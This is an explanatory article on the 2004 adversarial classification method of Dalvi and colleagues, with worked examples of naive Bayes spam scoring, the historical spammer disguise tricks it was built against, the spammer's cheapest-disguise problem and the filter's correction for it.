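# Spam filters that anticipate the spammer's best disguise: the 2004 adversarial classification method

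## Word-based spam filters and how spammers disguised mail by 2004

Adversarial classification is the task of sorting items into classes while somebody alters them to cause errors. In spam filtering, the standard example, a filter labels each incoming email as spam or legitimate, and spammers rewrite their messages so that the filter labels them legitimate. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos, Mausam, Sanghai and Verma, 2004) treats this contest as a game between two players and derives a filter that works out in advance how a cost-conscious spammer would disguise each message. All five researchers worked at the University of Washington, and they published the paper in August 2004 at KDD, a data-mining conference. Their method modifies the naive Bayes filter, which was the usual kind of spam filter by then.

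### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

A naive Bayes filter is trained on two piles of labelled mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages. It counts how many messages in each pile contain each word. A word found in 20% of the spam and 1% of the legitimate mail is 20 times as common in spam, and the natural logarithm of that ratio, 3.00, is the word's log odds. A positive value counts towards spam, a negative value counts against it, and a word equally common in both piles has a value of zero.

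To score a new message, the filter adds up the log odds of its words, together with a starting value for how common spam is overall:

log odds of message = ln(share of spam ÷ share of legitimate mail) + sum of the log odds of its words

The method is called "naive" because simple addition is correct only if words occur independently within each class. They don't, since words like "refinance" and "mortgage" tend to appear together, but the assumption lets the filter work from word counts alone, and in practice it sorts mail well.

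Suppose the labelled mail consists of 400 spam messages and 600 legitimate ones, with these invented counts:

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it | Ratio of frequencies | Log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| refinance | 80 (20%) | 6 (1%) | 20 | +3.00 |
| free | 120 (30%) | 36 (6%) | 5 | +1.61 |
| Thursday | 20 (5%) | 120 (20%) | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| meeting | 8 (2%) | 120 (20%) | 0.1 | −2.30 |

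The starting value is ln(400/600), or −0.41. A message whose only known words are "free" and "refinance" scores −0.41 + 3.00 + 1.61 = 4.20, which means odds of about 67 to 1 that it is spam, or a probability of 98.5%. (Some versions of the model also count the absence of a word as evidence. The example leaves that out.)

Researchers had proposed such filters in 1998, but an essay by the programmer Paul Graham made them popular. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) used about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, all from his own mail. He converted word counts into a spam probability for each word, kept the fifteen words furthest from neutral, and combined their probabilities by multiplication, which is equivalent to adding log odds. He reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 while blocking no legitimate mail. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) reported in *A Linguistics-Based Attack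 on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* that by March 2004 most widely used anti-spam products included a text classifier trained on the user's own mail, and that the majority of those classifiers were naive Bayes. Their list includes SpamAssassin, Mozilla Thunderbird and Apple Mail.

### Two kinds of error, and where to set the threshold

A spam filter can block a legitimate message, which is a false positive, or let a spam message through, which is a false negative. A missed spam takes the reader a second or so to delete, but a blocked legitimate message may be a job offer or a letter from a friend, and the reader may never learn that it came. Graham judged false positives to be an order of magnitude worse for most users. He also noticed that the better a filter gets, the less often people check what it has caught. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, a review of the field,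 likewise describes the quarantine folder as something users read irregularly or never.

So the filter should not block everything that is more likely spam than not. How sure it ought to be depends on the costs, and Dalvi and colleagues derive the answer from four numbers. They attach a utility, meaning a numerical gain or loss, to each combination of verdict and truth. Write p for the probability that a message is spam. The expected utility of blocking it is

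p × U(block, spam) + (1 − p) × U(block, legitimate)

and the expected utility of delivering it is

p × U(deliver, spam) + (1 − p) × U(deliver, legitimate).

Blocking is the better choice when the upper sum exceeds the lower one. Collecting the terms in p on one side and the terms in 1 − p on the other gives

p ÷ (1 − p) > [U(deliver, legitimate) − U(block, legitimate)] ÷ [U(block, spam) − U(deliver, spam)].

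The left side is the odds that the message is spam. The right side is the loss from a wrong verdict on legitimate mail divided by the loss from a wrong verdict on spam. The filter already computes the logarithm of the left side, so the blocking threshold is the logarithm of the right side.

In their experiments the authors gave every correct verdict a utility of +1 and every missed spam −1, and tried three penalties for blocking a legitimate message. With a penalty of 10 the fraction is (1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5, and the others follow in the same way:

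| Penalty for blocking a legitimate message | Odds of spam needed to block | Threshold in log odds | Threshold as a probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.5 to 1 | 1.70 | 84.6% |
| 100 | 50.5 to 1 | 3.92 | 98.1% |
| 1000 | 500.5 to 1 | 6.22 | 99.8% |

Graham's own cut-off, a probability of 0.9, means odds of 9 to 1, which the formula yields for a penalty of 17. (He also counted every legitimate occurrence of a word twice, so his filter was more reluctant to block than that number suggests.)

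The invented message scores 4.20, which is above the two lower thresholds but below the highest, so the filter already delivers it under the heaviest penalty. If the spammer appends the word "meeting", the score drops to 1.90 and the message also gets through at a penalty of 100. Adding "Thursday" as well lowers the score to 0.51, and the message passes at all three settings with its sales pitch unchanged. "Meeting" and "Thursday" are good words, meaning words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam, and adding them to get past a filter is called a word-insertion attack. The more a cost-sensitive filter protects legitimate mail, the fewer good words a spammer needs.

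### The disguises in circulation

Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, wrote that spammers had only two options against such a filter, to add more good words or to use fewer bad ones. Spammers were already trying both. The best record of their methods comes from John Graham-Cumming, who read a great deal of spam to improve POPFile, the free naive Bayes mail sorter he wrote. In a January 2003 talk, *The Spammer's Compendium*, Graham-Cumming (2003) sorted what he found into eleven tricks.

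Several spammers added innocent text that the recipient would not normally see. Some wrote random words in white on a white background. One pasted a news report on weapons inspections in Iraq inside a fake formatting tag, which mail programs do not display. Another sent a message in two parts, with a passage about leasing farms in the plain-text part and a mortgage offer in the formatted part that most people would read.

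Other tricks hid words typical of spam from the filter while keeping them readable to people. Spammers typed "M O R T G A G E" with spaces, replaced letters with digits ("V1DE0 T4PE"), or put an invisible comment in the middle of "millionaire". The most elaborate trick cut the whole text into vertical strips and reassembled them on screen as columns of a table, so a program reading the source found only fragments of words.

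Graham considered hiding bad words "a complete failure", and his numbers support him, at least for his own mail. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. In log odds, that is a rise from about 4.2 to about 8.5, so the misspelling roughly doubled the evidence against the message. Legitimate correspondents hardly ever write "V1agra", so once a filter has seen it in a few labelled spams, the spelling becomes one of the surest signs of spam. A new misspelling therefore helps only the spammers who use it first.

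### Did inserted words work?

People disagreed about whether spammers could get past filters by inserting innocent words. Graham doubted it, arguing that the words that make a message look legitimate depend on the reader. Most words drawn at random from a dictionary are either new to the filter or neutral, so they barely change the score. The words that would change it are the names of a reader's friends and the jargon of his job, which a stranger does not know. For Graham, the name of the programming language Lisp worked almost as a password.

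Graham-Cumming tested this on his own filter, presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, and later described them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He then gave the attacker feedback by putting a web bug in each copy, a remote image that notifies the sender when somebody opens the message. He trained another Bayesian filter on the words in the copies that had arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message past that user's filter.

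So a determined attacker could find good words, but the effort made no commercial sense for one inbox, and switching off remote images was enough to stop him. There were easier ways to find such words. In a mailing-list exchange that February, Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, reported that around 40% of the uncommon words appearing online near his own email address were "pure ham", ham meaning legitimate mail. Peters (2004), in the same exchange, had seen spammers reply to a person's public mailing-list post with the full original text attached, which almost guarantees good words. But he pointed out that a reader who opens a reply to his own post and finds an advertisement is more likely to be angry than to buy.

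The other much-discussed experiment came from the University of California, Davis, also in 2004. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, took one very short spam message and added between 10 and 400 random words to it, making 1,000 variants at each length. They drew the words either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words with the spammy ones removed, and ran the results through two filters that they had trained on public mail collections. CRM114, which looks at sequences of words as well as single ones, missed nothing. SpamBayes, which can also answer "unsure", did much worse. With 50 common words added it called 984 of the 1,000 variants unsure and none legitimate. With 100 it passed 943 as legitimate, and with 200 it passed every one. Dictionary words worked far less well and needed roughly four times the quantity. (Graham-Cumming's 2006 summary has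 50 common words getting a message past SpamBayes, which is true only if "unsure" counts as past.)

The SpamBayes developers doubted the experiment's results. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, objected that the test message had lost nearly all its headers, the routing and sender lines that filters rely on heavily, and that the spam and the legitimate mail came from different sources. Pitt (2004), in the same thread, suspected that 3,000 legitimate messages from a public archive contain many more common words than one person's mail does. Meyer then reran the experiment. The attack succeeded again with the public collections, and 781 of 1,000 messages with 100 added words passed as legitimate. When he trained the filter on his own mail, no message passed as legitimate, regardless of how many words he added or which of three training methods he used.

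Meyer used the same header-poor message both times, so the difference came from the training mail. This fits Graham's argument about personal vocabulary quite well. But the test covered one developer's mailbox and was run by someone with a stake in the result. Even there, under one training scheme, 300 added words moved 903 of the 1,000 messages from "spam" to "unsure". A filter shared by a whole organisation is also closer to the public-archive case than to Meyer's, and Wittel and Wu noted that shared filters are easier both to install and to attack.

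Commercial interests also made the question harder to settle. Graham-Cumming observed that the companies claiming inserted words defeated Bayesian filters sold other kinds of filter, while those who denied it had Bayesian ones. As of mid-2004, the evidence suggested that random words did little, but that a spammer who knew which words a filter favoured could beat it. Later researchers measured the effect of well-chosen words much more carefully.

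### Why the 2004 authors wanted a different kind of filter

Dalvi and colleagues took it as established that spammers had soon learned to fool naive Bayes filters by inserting "non-spam" words and breaking up spam words with punctuation, and that each fix to the filters had led to new tricks. They complained that the only remedy was for people to keep rebuilding the filter by hand, and they saw the same problem in fraud detection, computer intrusion detection and web search.

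Graham-Cumming's catalogue supports the authors on one part of the filter, the code that turns a raw email into a list of words. For nearly every trick, he had written or was planning a repair, such as stripping out the comments, rejoining the spaced letters or keeping track of the background colour. The authors overstated their case on the word weights, because users retrained those by marking messages as spam. Graham was hopeful about Bayesian filters because they would change as the spam changed. Zdziarski (2008), a filter author, recalled in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that most of his colleagues had expected learning filters to spare them the cat-and-mouse game, but wrote that machine learning had ended up in it anyway.

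Retraining works only on disguises that have already arrived, and it can make a filter block more legitimate mail. Stern and colleagues added 100 common English words to the body of every spam message in a public test collection, both in the mail used to train a naive Bayes filter and in the mail used to test it. The filter still caught nearly all the spam, but it also blocked more legitimate mail, because it had learned to treat common words as signs of spam. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 85% to 67%, and from 94% to 84% in a version that used only the most informative words.

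Machine-learning researchers already had methods for data that change over time, a problem they call concept drift. Those methods allow the source of the data to change but, as Dalvi and colleagues objected, do not allow that change to depend on the classifier. In the invented example, "meeting" has log odds of −2.30, the lowest of the four words. Once spammers start adding it, a drift-tracking learner will register that "meeting" has become more common in spam, just as it would register a seasonal rise in "Christmas", but it cannot represent that spammers chose the word because of its score in the filter. A filter that could represent this would not need to wait for the change, since its own weights already show which words a well-informed spammer would add next. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that "complete automation will never be possible", but they hoped to make the upkeep faster and cheaper.

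## The game, and the spammer's cheapest disguise

The 2004 game has two players, a filter and one spammer. The filter learns from labelled mail, then sorts a separate set of test messages. The spammer may rewrite the spam in the test set before it reaches the filter, but he cannot change legitimate messages.

Dalvi and colleagues define the game for any sorting task with an opponent, so they call the two classes "malicious" and "innocent". An item is a list of features, each with a set of possible values. For mail, the simplest choice is one feature per word in the vocabulary, with the values "present" and "absent". The game has only one spammer, who only wants to get his spam delivered. They leave to later work the cases of several spammers at once and of an opponent who tries to make the filter block legitimate mail.

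### What each player gains and pays

The filter's utilities are the ones that fix its blocking threshold. The spammer has utilities of his own, and in the authors' tests the two sets looked like this:

| Outcome | Filter's utility | Spammer's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam delivered | −1 | 20 |
| Spam blocked | +1 | 0 |
| Legitimate mail delivered | +1 | 0 |
| Legitimate mail blocked | −10, −100 or −1000 | 0 |

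In the general definition, the spammer also loses something when the filter blocks his message. The tests set that loss to zero, which changes nothing important, because his decisions depend only on the difference between the first two rows, which is his gain from a successful disguise (20 here).

Both players also have costs. The spammer's cost of altering a message is the sum of the costs of changing each feature, and leaving a feature alone costs nothing. These costs need not be financial. An advertisement padded with irrelevant words, or stripped of the word "free", probably sells less, and the authors expect a spammer to stop altering a message before it no longer helps to sell the product. The filter's costs come from measuring features, or finding out their values.

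Write x for a message, y for its true class, A(x) for the message after the spammer has dealt with it, and C(A(x)) for the filter's verdict on what arrives. The two expected utilities are then

filter: Σ P(x, y) × [U_filter(C(A(x)), y) − cost of the features measured]

spammer: Σ P(x, y) × [U_spammer(C(A(x)), y) − cost of changing x into A(x)]

Each sum covers all possible messages of both classes, weighted by how often they occur. In practice, an average over the test messages replaces it. The verdict C(A(x)) appears in both formulas, so neither player can work out the best move without an assumption about what the other will do.

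Measurement costs can make it worthwhile for a filter to ignore some features. A feature is worth measuring only if it raises expected utility by more than its measurement cost, but its contribution depends on which others the filter already measures, so finding the best set could mean trying every combination. The authors used a shortcut called greedy forward selection, which starts with no features and keeps adding the one that helps most. Measurement costs played no role for spam, because looking up one more word takes a computer almost no work, and the authors acknowledge that spam left this part of their framework untested. These costs matter more in a field like counter-terrorism, where measuring a feature can take many staff and expensive equipment, and can intrude on people's privacy. In spam filtering, the choice of features still affects the spammer, who gains nothing by adding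 a word that the filter does not count.

### The order of moves

Dalvi and colleagues did not look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would want to abandon alone, mainly because computing one is intractable in general. They fixed an order of moves that they thought closer to practice:

1. The filter learns from unaltered mail and sorts messages as if nobody tampered with them. This is the plain filter, with its cost-sensitive threshold.
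2. The spammer works out the best way to alter each spam message against the plain filter.
3. The filter works out the best reply to those alterations. This is the adversary-aware filter.

Most of their analysis stops after a single round. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) call this a "forward myopic" version of the game because each player responds to the opponent's last move without planning for the next one.

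The spammer's move rests on two assumptions. Assumption 1 is complete information: both players know all the costs and utilities on both sides, and the spammer also knows the plain filter itself, including which words it counts, its estimate of how common spam is, and how often each word occurs in each class of its training mail. Assumption 2 is that the spammer believes he is facing the plain filter, which is unaware of him. The combination is rather odd, because the spammer knows the filter in detail but does not consider that it might respond.

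The method's assumption of complete information is standard in game theory, but it has drawn the most criticism. Dalvi and colleagues concede that it is unlikely to hold in practice, though they think each player can usually make a rough guess at the other's parameters. Rios Insua and colleagues call it unrealistic for security, where opponents try to conceal what they know. They write that attackers almost never have perfect knowledge of a system, except perhaps insiders, but allow that an attacker who moves second has some time to study it. Graham-Cumming's 10,000 test messages to a single user give an idea of how much work such study can take.

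A cautious designer might assume that the spammer has complete information, because a spammer who knew less could do no better against the plain filter. But the filter's reply also depends on the spammer's costs and gain. If the designer guesses those wrongly, the filter prepares for a disguise that the spammer would not choose, and the worst-case assumption about the spammer's knowledge gives no protection.

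### A worked example

Suppose that a plain filter guards a mailing list on linguistics, and that a spam message has log odds of 4.0. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail the threshold is 1.70, so the gap is 4.0 − 1.70 = 2.30 and the filter blocks the message. To get it through, the spammer has to lower its log odds by at least 2.30. He has four good words to choose from, and he might count their cost in either of two ways, at one unit per word or at 0.1 per character:

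| Word added | Drop in log odds | Cost per word | Cost at 0.1 per character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| meeting | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| linguistics | 1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| thesis | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| seminar | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

These numbers are invented and belong to a different filter from the one in the earlier table, so "meeting" lowers the score less here. The drop also accounts for the word's earlier absence, which the previous example left out. When a filter has a yes-or-no feature for each word, a missing word is evidence too. In the earlier table, "meeting" was missing from 98% of spam and 80% of legitimate mail, so its absence contributed ln(0.98 ÷ 0.80), or +0.20. Adding the word replaces +0.20 with −2.30, a drop of about 2.5.

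No single word in the new example closes a gap of 2.30. Of the sixteen possible selections from the four words, including the empty one, six are enough:

| Words added | Drop in log odds | Cost at one unit per word | Cost at 0.1 per character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| meeting, linguistics | 2.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| meeting, thesis, seminar | 2.8 | 3 | 2.0 |
| linguistics, thesis, seminar | 2.7 | 3 | 2.4 |
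| meeting, linguistics, thesis | 3.3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| meeting, linguistics, seminar | 3.2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| all four | 4.0 | 4 | 3.1 |

"Meeting" plus "linguistics" is the lowest-cost selection under both ways of counting. It lowers the log odds to 1.5 and the gap to −0.20, so the plain filter delivers the message. Dalvi and colleagues use the term "minimum-cost camouflage" for the lowest-cost altered version of a message that the plain filter lets through.

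The spammer uses it only if it costs less than he gains. Here he pays 2 for a gain of 20 and comes out 18 ahead. He could easily afford a third word as a safety margin, but under Assumption 2 he has no reason to buy one. If the cheapest disguise cost 20 or more, he would send the message as it was and let the filter block it. (The authors describe their tests as allowing 20 added words at one unit each. By the strict form of their rule, the spammer would stop at 19.)

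As in the earlier example, a higher penalty makes the spammer's job easier. At a penalty of 100, the gap shrinks to 0.08 and any one of the four words is enough. At 1000, the message gets through without any of them.

The two ways of counting costs can give different results. If the gap were 2.6, adding "meeting" and "linguistics" would not quite close it. Four three-word disguises would then tie for the lowest cost per word, but counting by character would leave a single best choice, "meeting", "thesis" and "seminar", at a cost of 2.0. A filter that tries to anticipate the spammer therefore has to count costs the same way he does.

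### The same problem as an integer linear program

With thousands of words to choose from, the spammer cannot list every selection. Dalvi and colleagues therefore write his problem as an integer linear program, in which one minimises a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within limits, using variables that take only whole-number values. For every feature i and every value v that the spammer could give it, let δ(i, v) be 1 if he makes that change and 0 if he does not. The program is

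minimise Σ cost(i, v) × δ(i, v)

subject to Σ drop(i, v) × δ(i, v) ≥ gap

and, for each feature i, the sum of δ(i, v) over all its values ≤ 1.

The first line is the total cost of the changes, and the second requires the changes to close the gap. The third stops the spammer from giving one feature two values. It has no effect when he can only add words, because an absent word can change in only one way. It matters if he can replace a word with one of several synonyms. In the example, with each variable named by its word's initial, the program minimises m + l + t + s while keeping 1.3m + 1.2l + 0.8t + 0.7s at 2.3 or more.

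The program is linear only because naive Bayes scores each word separately and adds the scores. Adding "thesis" lowers the total by 0.8 whatever else the message contains, so the spammer can add up the drops from each new word. A filter such as CRM114 also scores sequences of words, so the effect of a new word would depend on its neighbours, and this program would no longer describe the spammer's problem.

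### Why the problem is hard

The spammer can add only whole words, which makes the cheapest disguise harder to find. If he could add fractions of words, he would rank the words by how much they lower the score per unit of cost, then add them in that order until he had closed the gap. At a cost of 0.1 per character, the ranking is "meeting" (1.86), "thesis" (1.33), "linguistics" (1.09) and "seminar" (1.00). He would add all of "meeting" and "thesis", which together lower the score by 2.1, and a sixth of "linguistics", for a total cost of about 1.48. Adding all three words in full costs 2.4, although "meeting" and "linguistics" alone would close the gap at a cost of 1.8.

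*Analysis of Divide & Conquer strategies for the 0-1 Minimization Knapsack Problem* (Morales and Martínez, 2019) gives an even smaller example of the same failure. A buyer who needs a capacity of 40 can have 100 for a price of 4, or 40 for a price of 2. The first item offers more capacity for the money, so it ranks first, and the buyer pays twice what he needs to. For a spammer who can only add words, ranking is sure to find the cheapest disguise if every word costs the same, since he then takes the words with the largest drops first.

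With unequal costs, the spammer's problem contains the 0-1 knapsack problem, a famous problem in which items of known weight and value must be chosen for a bag with a weight limit so that the contents are worth as much as possible. It is called "0-1" because each item goes in whole or stays out. Choosing what to pack is the same as choosing what to leave behind, and the best choice leaves behind the least valuable set of items that weighs at least the total weight of all the items minus the limit. Morales and Martínez include a proof that a solution to either version gives a solution to the other.

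The spammer's problem is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, because any knapsack problem can be rewritten as a spammer's problem. Each item becomes a good word, its weight becomes the drop in log odds from that word, and its value becomes the word's cost. The gap is the weight that must be left out of the knapsack. The words in the cheapest disguise are then the items to leave out. A method that always found the cheapest disguise quickly would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly too. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

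The knapsack problem is only "weakly" NP-hard, as Ciccarelli, Furini and colleagues (2026) mention in *Inclusion-wise extremal knapsack problems are (mostly) hard to approximate*. The difficulty comes from large or very precise numbers. When the weights are small whole numbers, dynamic programming can still solve the problem in reasonable time by breaking it into overlapping smaller problems, solving each one once, and storing the answers for reuse.

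### How FindMCC finds the cheapest disguise

Log odds are not whole numbers, so Dalvi and colleagues first round them to a grid. On a grid of tenths, the gap in the example becomes 23 steps and the four drops become 13, 12, 8 and 7. Their procedure, called FindMCC after the minimum-cost camouflage, then finds the cheapest way to lower the score by w steps using only the first i features. It works as follows:

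- If w is zero or less, the spammer has already closed the gap, and the cost is 0.
- If w is positive and no features remain, he cannot close it, and the cost is infinite.
- Otherwise, take the last of the i features and go through the values it could have, skipping any that would raise the score. For each value, subtract its drop from w, find the cheapest way to cover the rest with the other i − 1 features, and add the cost of the change. Keep the cheapest total and the list of changes that produced it.

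The values in the third step always include the feature's current value, which has a drop and a cost of zero. Choosing it leaves the feature unchanged. To solve the whole problem, the spammer runs FindMCC with all the features and the full gap.

The table shows the smaller problems that come up in the example, where each word costs one unit and the words are in the order "meeting", "linguistics", "thesis", "seminar". The needed drops are in ordinary log odds. I've left out the smallest problems, in which only "meeting" remains. That word covers a drop of at most 1.3, at a cost of 1.

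| Words available | Drop needed | Cost without the last word | Cost with the last word | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| meeting, linguistics | 2.3 | impossible | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| meeting, linguistics | 1.6 | impossible | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| meeting, linguistics | 1.5 | impossible | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| meeting, linguistics | 0.8 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| the first two and thesis | 2.3 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 |
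| the first two and thesis | 1.6 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| all four | 2.3 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 |

The last row covers the full problem. If the spammer adds "seminar", he still needs a drop of 1.6 from the other three words, which costs 2 more, for a total of 3. If he leaves it out, he needs the full drop of 2.3 from those three, which costs 2, as the fifth row shows. Following the cheaper option back up the table, he also leaves out "thesis" and adds "meeting" and "linguistics".

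The running time is at most proportional to the gap, measured in grid steps, times the total number of values the features can take. In the example that is 23 × 8 = 184 steps, which is slower than checking the sixteen selections one by one. But with 1,000 words the bound rises only to 23 × 2,000 = 46,000, while the number of selections has 302 digits. "Adversarial Classification" calls the method "pseudo-linear" because the time grows in proportion to the number of features. It also grows with the size of the gap and the fineness of the grid, so a grid of hundredths takes ten times as long as a grid of tenths.

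Rounding makes the answer approximate. On a coarse grid of 0.5, with rounding to the nearest step, the gap becomes 5 steps, "meeting" 3 and "thesis" 2. Those two words then seem to close the gap, but their true drop is only 2.1, so the filter would still block the message. A careful spammer could round the gap up and the drops down, but then "meeting" and "linguistics" count as 2 steps each, and he adds a third word that he doesn't need. A finer grid removes both errors, and Dalvi and colleagues point out that their method can reach any desired precision if it runs for longer.

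### Two pruning rules

Two cases remain slow, messages with very large gaps and features with very many possible values. The authors give a pruning rule for each.

The first rule picks out messages that are not worth disguising. It finds the change that lowers the score most per unit of cost. If that rate is lower than the gap divided by the spammer's gain, he should leave the message alone. His gain is 20, so he will spend less than 20 in total and cannot lower the score by more than 20 times the best rate. In the example, each word costs one unit and the best rate is 1.3, from "meeting", so the rule rejects any message with a gap above 26. The example message needs a rate of only 2.30 ÷ 20 = 0.115, so the rule does not reject it.

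A message can pass even when no disguise exists for it. A message with a gap of 5 would also pass, but all four words together lower the score by only 4.0, so FindMCC would return an infinite cost.

The second rule shortens the list of changes, and it helps when many changes have the same cost. If a feature could take several new values at one price, only the value with the largest drop is worth considering. A spammer who can replace "free" with any of five synonyms at one unit each needs to look at only the best of them. Then, among all the changes at a given price, sort by drop and keep only as many from the top as it takes to close the gap. At one unit per word, "meeting" and "linguistics" already close it, so the spammer can strike "thesis" and "seminar" off the list before FindMCC starts. At 0.1 per character the rule removes nothing, because only "meeting" and "seminar" have the same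 price and their combined drop is 2.0. (The authors seem to have printed the two inequalities for this cut-off the wrong way round. The version given here is the one that works.)

Dalvi and colleagues write that this pruning never affects the optimal solution, which is true if each feature has only one cost. It can fail if the same feature has a cheap change and an expensive one. Suppose the gap is 10, and the spammer can alter each of two words either for a drop of 5 at a cost of 1 or for a drop of 4.9 at a cost of 0.1. A third word offers a drop of 1 at a cost of 1. His best disguise is the two cheap changes plus the third word, for a total cost of 1.2. But the two expensive changes close the gap by themselves, and each costs the same as changing the third word, so the rule removes the third word and his total cost rises to 2. In the paper's spam tests every feature had a single cost, so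 the flaw could not have affected the results.

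## How the filter corrects for the disguise

With "meeting" and "linguistics" added, the example message has log odds of 1.5 and a gap of −0.20, and the plain filter delivers it. The plain score depends on how often spammers write such a message before any disguise. Once they disguise their mail, they may send that message far more often than they write it, because several originals can end up as the same disguised message. The adversary-aware filter recomputes the score using how often they send it.

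### The one probability that changes

The spammer's disguises change only one of the numbers used to score a message, the probability of the received message given that it is spam. The other numbers stay the same because the spammer cannot alter legitimate mail and sends as many messages as before.

Write x′ for the message as received and x for a possible original. Dalvi and colleagues start from the general form

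P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) × P(the spammer turns x into x′)

where the sum covers every possible spam message and P(x | spam) comes from the word counts of the plain filter. Under complete information, the filter's designer can work out what the spammer would do with each original, so the last factor is always 1 or 0. The sum then covers only the originals that he would turn into x′. One of them may be x′ itself, and the authors write that case separately:

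P_A(x′ | spam) = [sum of P(x | spam) over all other originals that he would disguise as x′] + I(x′) × P(x′ | spam)

I(x′) is 1 if the spammer would send x′ unaltered, either because the plain filter already delivers it or because no disguise would be worthwhile. Otherwise, I(x′) is 0.

In the example, let "meeting" occur in 2% of undisguised spam and "linguistics" in 1%. A spam message without "meeting" is then 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49 times as probable as the same message with it. For "linguistics" the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99. Four originals end up as the received message:

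| Original contains | Its gap | Spammer adds | Probability given spam, relative to the received message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both words | −0.20 | nothing | 1 |
| "linguistics" only | 1.10 | "meeting" | 49 |
| "meeting" only | 1.00 | "linguistics" | 99 |
| neither word | 2.30 | both | 49 × 99 = 4851 |

The last column adds up to 5000, so the corrected probability is 5000 times the naive one. The correction adds ln 5000 = 8.52 to the log odds, which raises the gap from −0.20 to +8.32. The filter now blocks the disguised message by a wider margin than the original, which had a gap of 2.30.

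The factor of 5000 is also 1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.01), where 0.02 and 0.01 are the fractions of spam that normally contain "meeting" and "linguistics". The calculation treats every spam message of this kind as containing both words, because the spammer would have added whichever was missing. The drops of 1.3 and 1.2 imply that "meeting" occurs in about 7% of legitimate mail and "linguistics" in about 3%. "Meeting" used to change the score by −1.25 and now changes it by +2.66, and "linguistics" goes from −1.18 to +3.43. So in a message like this one, a good word becomes a strong sign of spam, and the rarer it is in legitimate mail, the stronger the sign.

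The factor I(x′) can also make the adversary-aware filter deliver a message that the plain filter blocks. Suppose the original message arrives undisguised, with its gap of 2.30. The spammer could have disguised it at a cost of 2 for a gain of 20, so I(x′) is 0. No other original leads to it either, since a successful disguise never produces a message that the plain filter blocks. Its corrected probability given spam is therefore zero, and the adversary-aware filter delivers it. The method assumes that only a legitimate sender would have left such a message unchanged. The filter therefore delivers legitimate mail that the plain filter blocked by mistake, which is how Dalvi and colleagues explain a fall in false positives in their tests. It also delivers spam whose sender didn't bother to disguise it.

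### What the correction takes for granted

The analysis of the spammer's strategy used Assumptions 1 and 2, and the filter's response needs three more. Assumption 3 is that the spammer always plays his optimal strategy. This is a strong assumption about someone who mails the same text to a million people with different filters. The method also does not account for the spammer's best response to the corrected filter, a limitation Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out in this kind of method.

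Assumption 4 is that nobody has tampered with the training mail. The correction depends on how often "meeting" occurs in spam before any disguise. If spammers had already added it to half of the training spam, it would appear in 51% of the spam and 7% of the legitimate mail, and even the plain filter would count it as a sign of spam. Spammers would then turn to other good words, and the method would correct for those. By 2004 this assumption was doubtful for freshly collected spam, because spammers were already padding their messages with innocent text.

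Assumption 5 requires that every change cost the spammer something, and that changing a feature directly never cost more than changing it through an intermediate value. The second condition is called the triangle inequality. Dalvi and colleagues argue that it holds in most real domains, because a spammer can always go through the intermediate value if that costs less.

The condition holds if the spammer can only add words, but it can fail if he replaces words with synonyms. "Bright" can replace "clever" and "shiny" can replace "bright", but "shiny" is not a synonym for "clever". In one test, the spammer could change a word only to one of its own synonyms. The paper calls the costs in all its tests metrics, which implies that they satisfy the triangle inequality. That claim seems too strong for the synonym test.

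### Why the filter cannot list every original

The example has only four possible originals because so few words matter in it. The spammer may have added any of the words that the filter recognises in a message, so a message with 100 such words has 2^100 possible originals, a 31-digit number. The filter would have to solve the spammer's problem for each of them.

Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, works out how the number of possibilities grows with the size n of the filter's vocabulary. It grows in proportion to n if the spammer alters at most one word, and in proportion to n² if he alters at most two. Without any limit it reaches 2^n, which is about 18 quadrillion for the 54-word vocabulary in Gallego Alcalá's own spam experiment.

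Dalvi and colleagues avoid the listing by working backwards from the received message, one word at a time.

### Undoing one change at a time

Lemma 5.1 gives a test that every added word must pass. If x′ is the cheapest disguise of some original message, then undoing any single change must produce a message that the plain filter blocks. Otherwise, the spammer could have skipped that change and had a cheaper disguise.

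To apply the lemma, the filter takes each word in the received message, adds its drop to the gap, and checks whether the result is positive. Suppose that the example message also contains "please", a very weak good word, and "free", which raises the spam score:

| Word | Drop from adding it | Gap without it | Could the spammer have added it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| meeting | 1.3 | 1.10 | yes |
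| linguistics | 1.2 | 1.00 | yes |
| please | 0.1 | −0.10 | no |
| free | −1.8 | −2.00 | no |

If a change passes this test, the spammer would want to disguise the message without the added word, but he might have disguised it differently. So the filter also runs FindMCC on the message without the word and checks that the cheapest disguise is the message it received. GV is the set of changes that pass both checks. In the example, it contains two changes, adding "meeting" and adding "linguistics".

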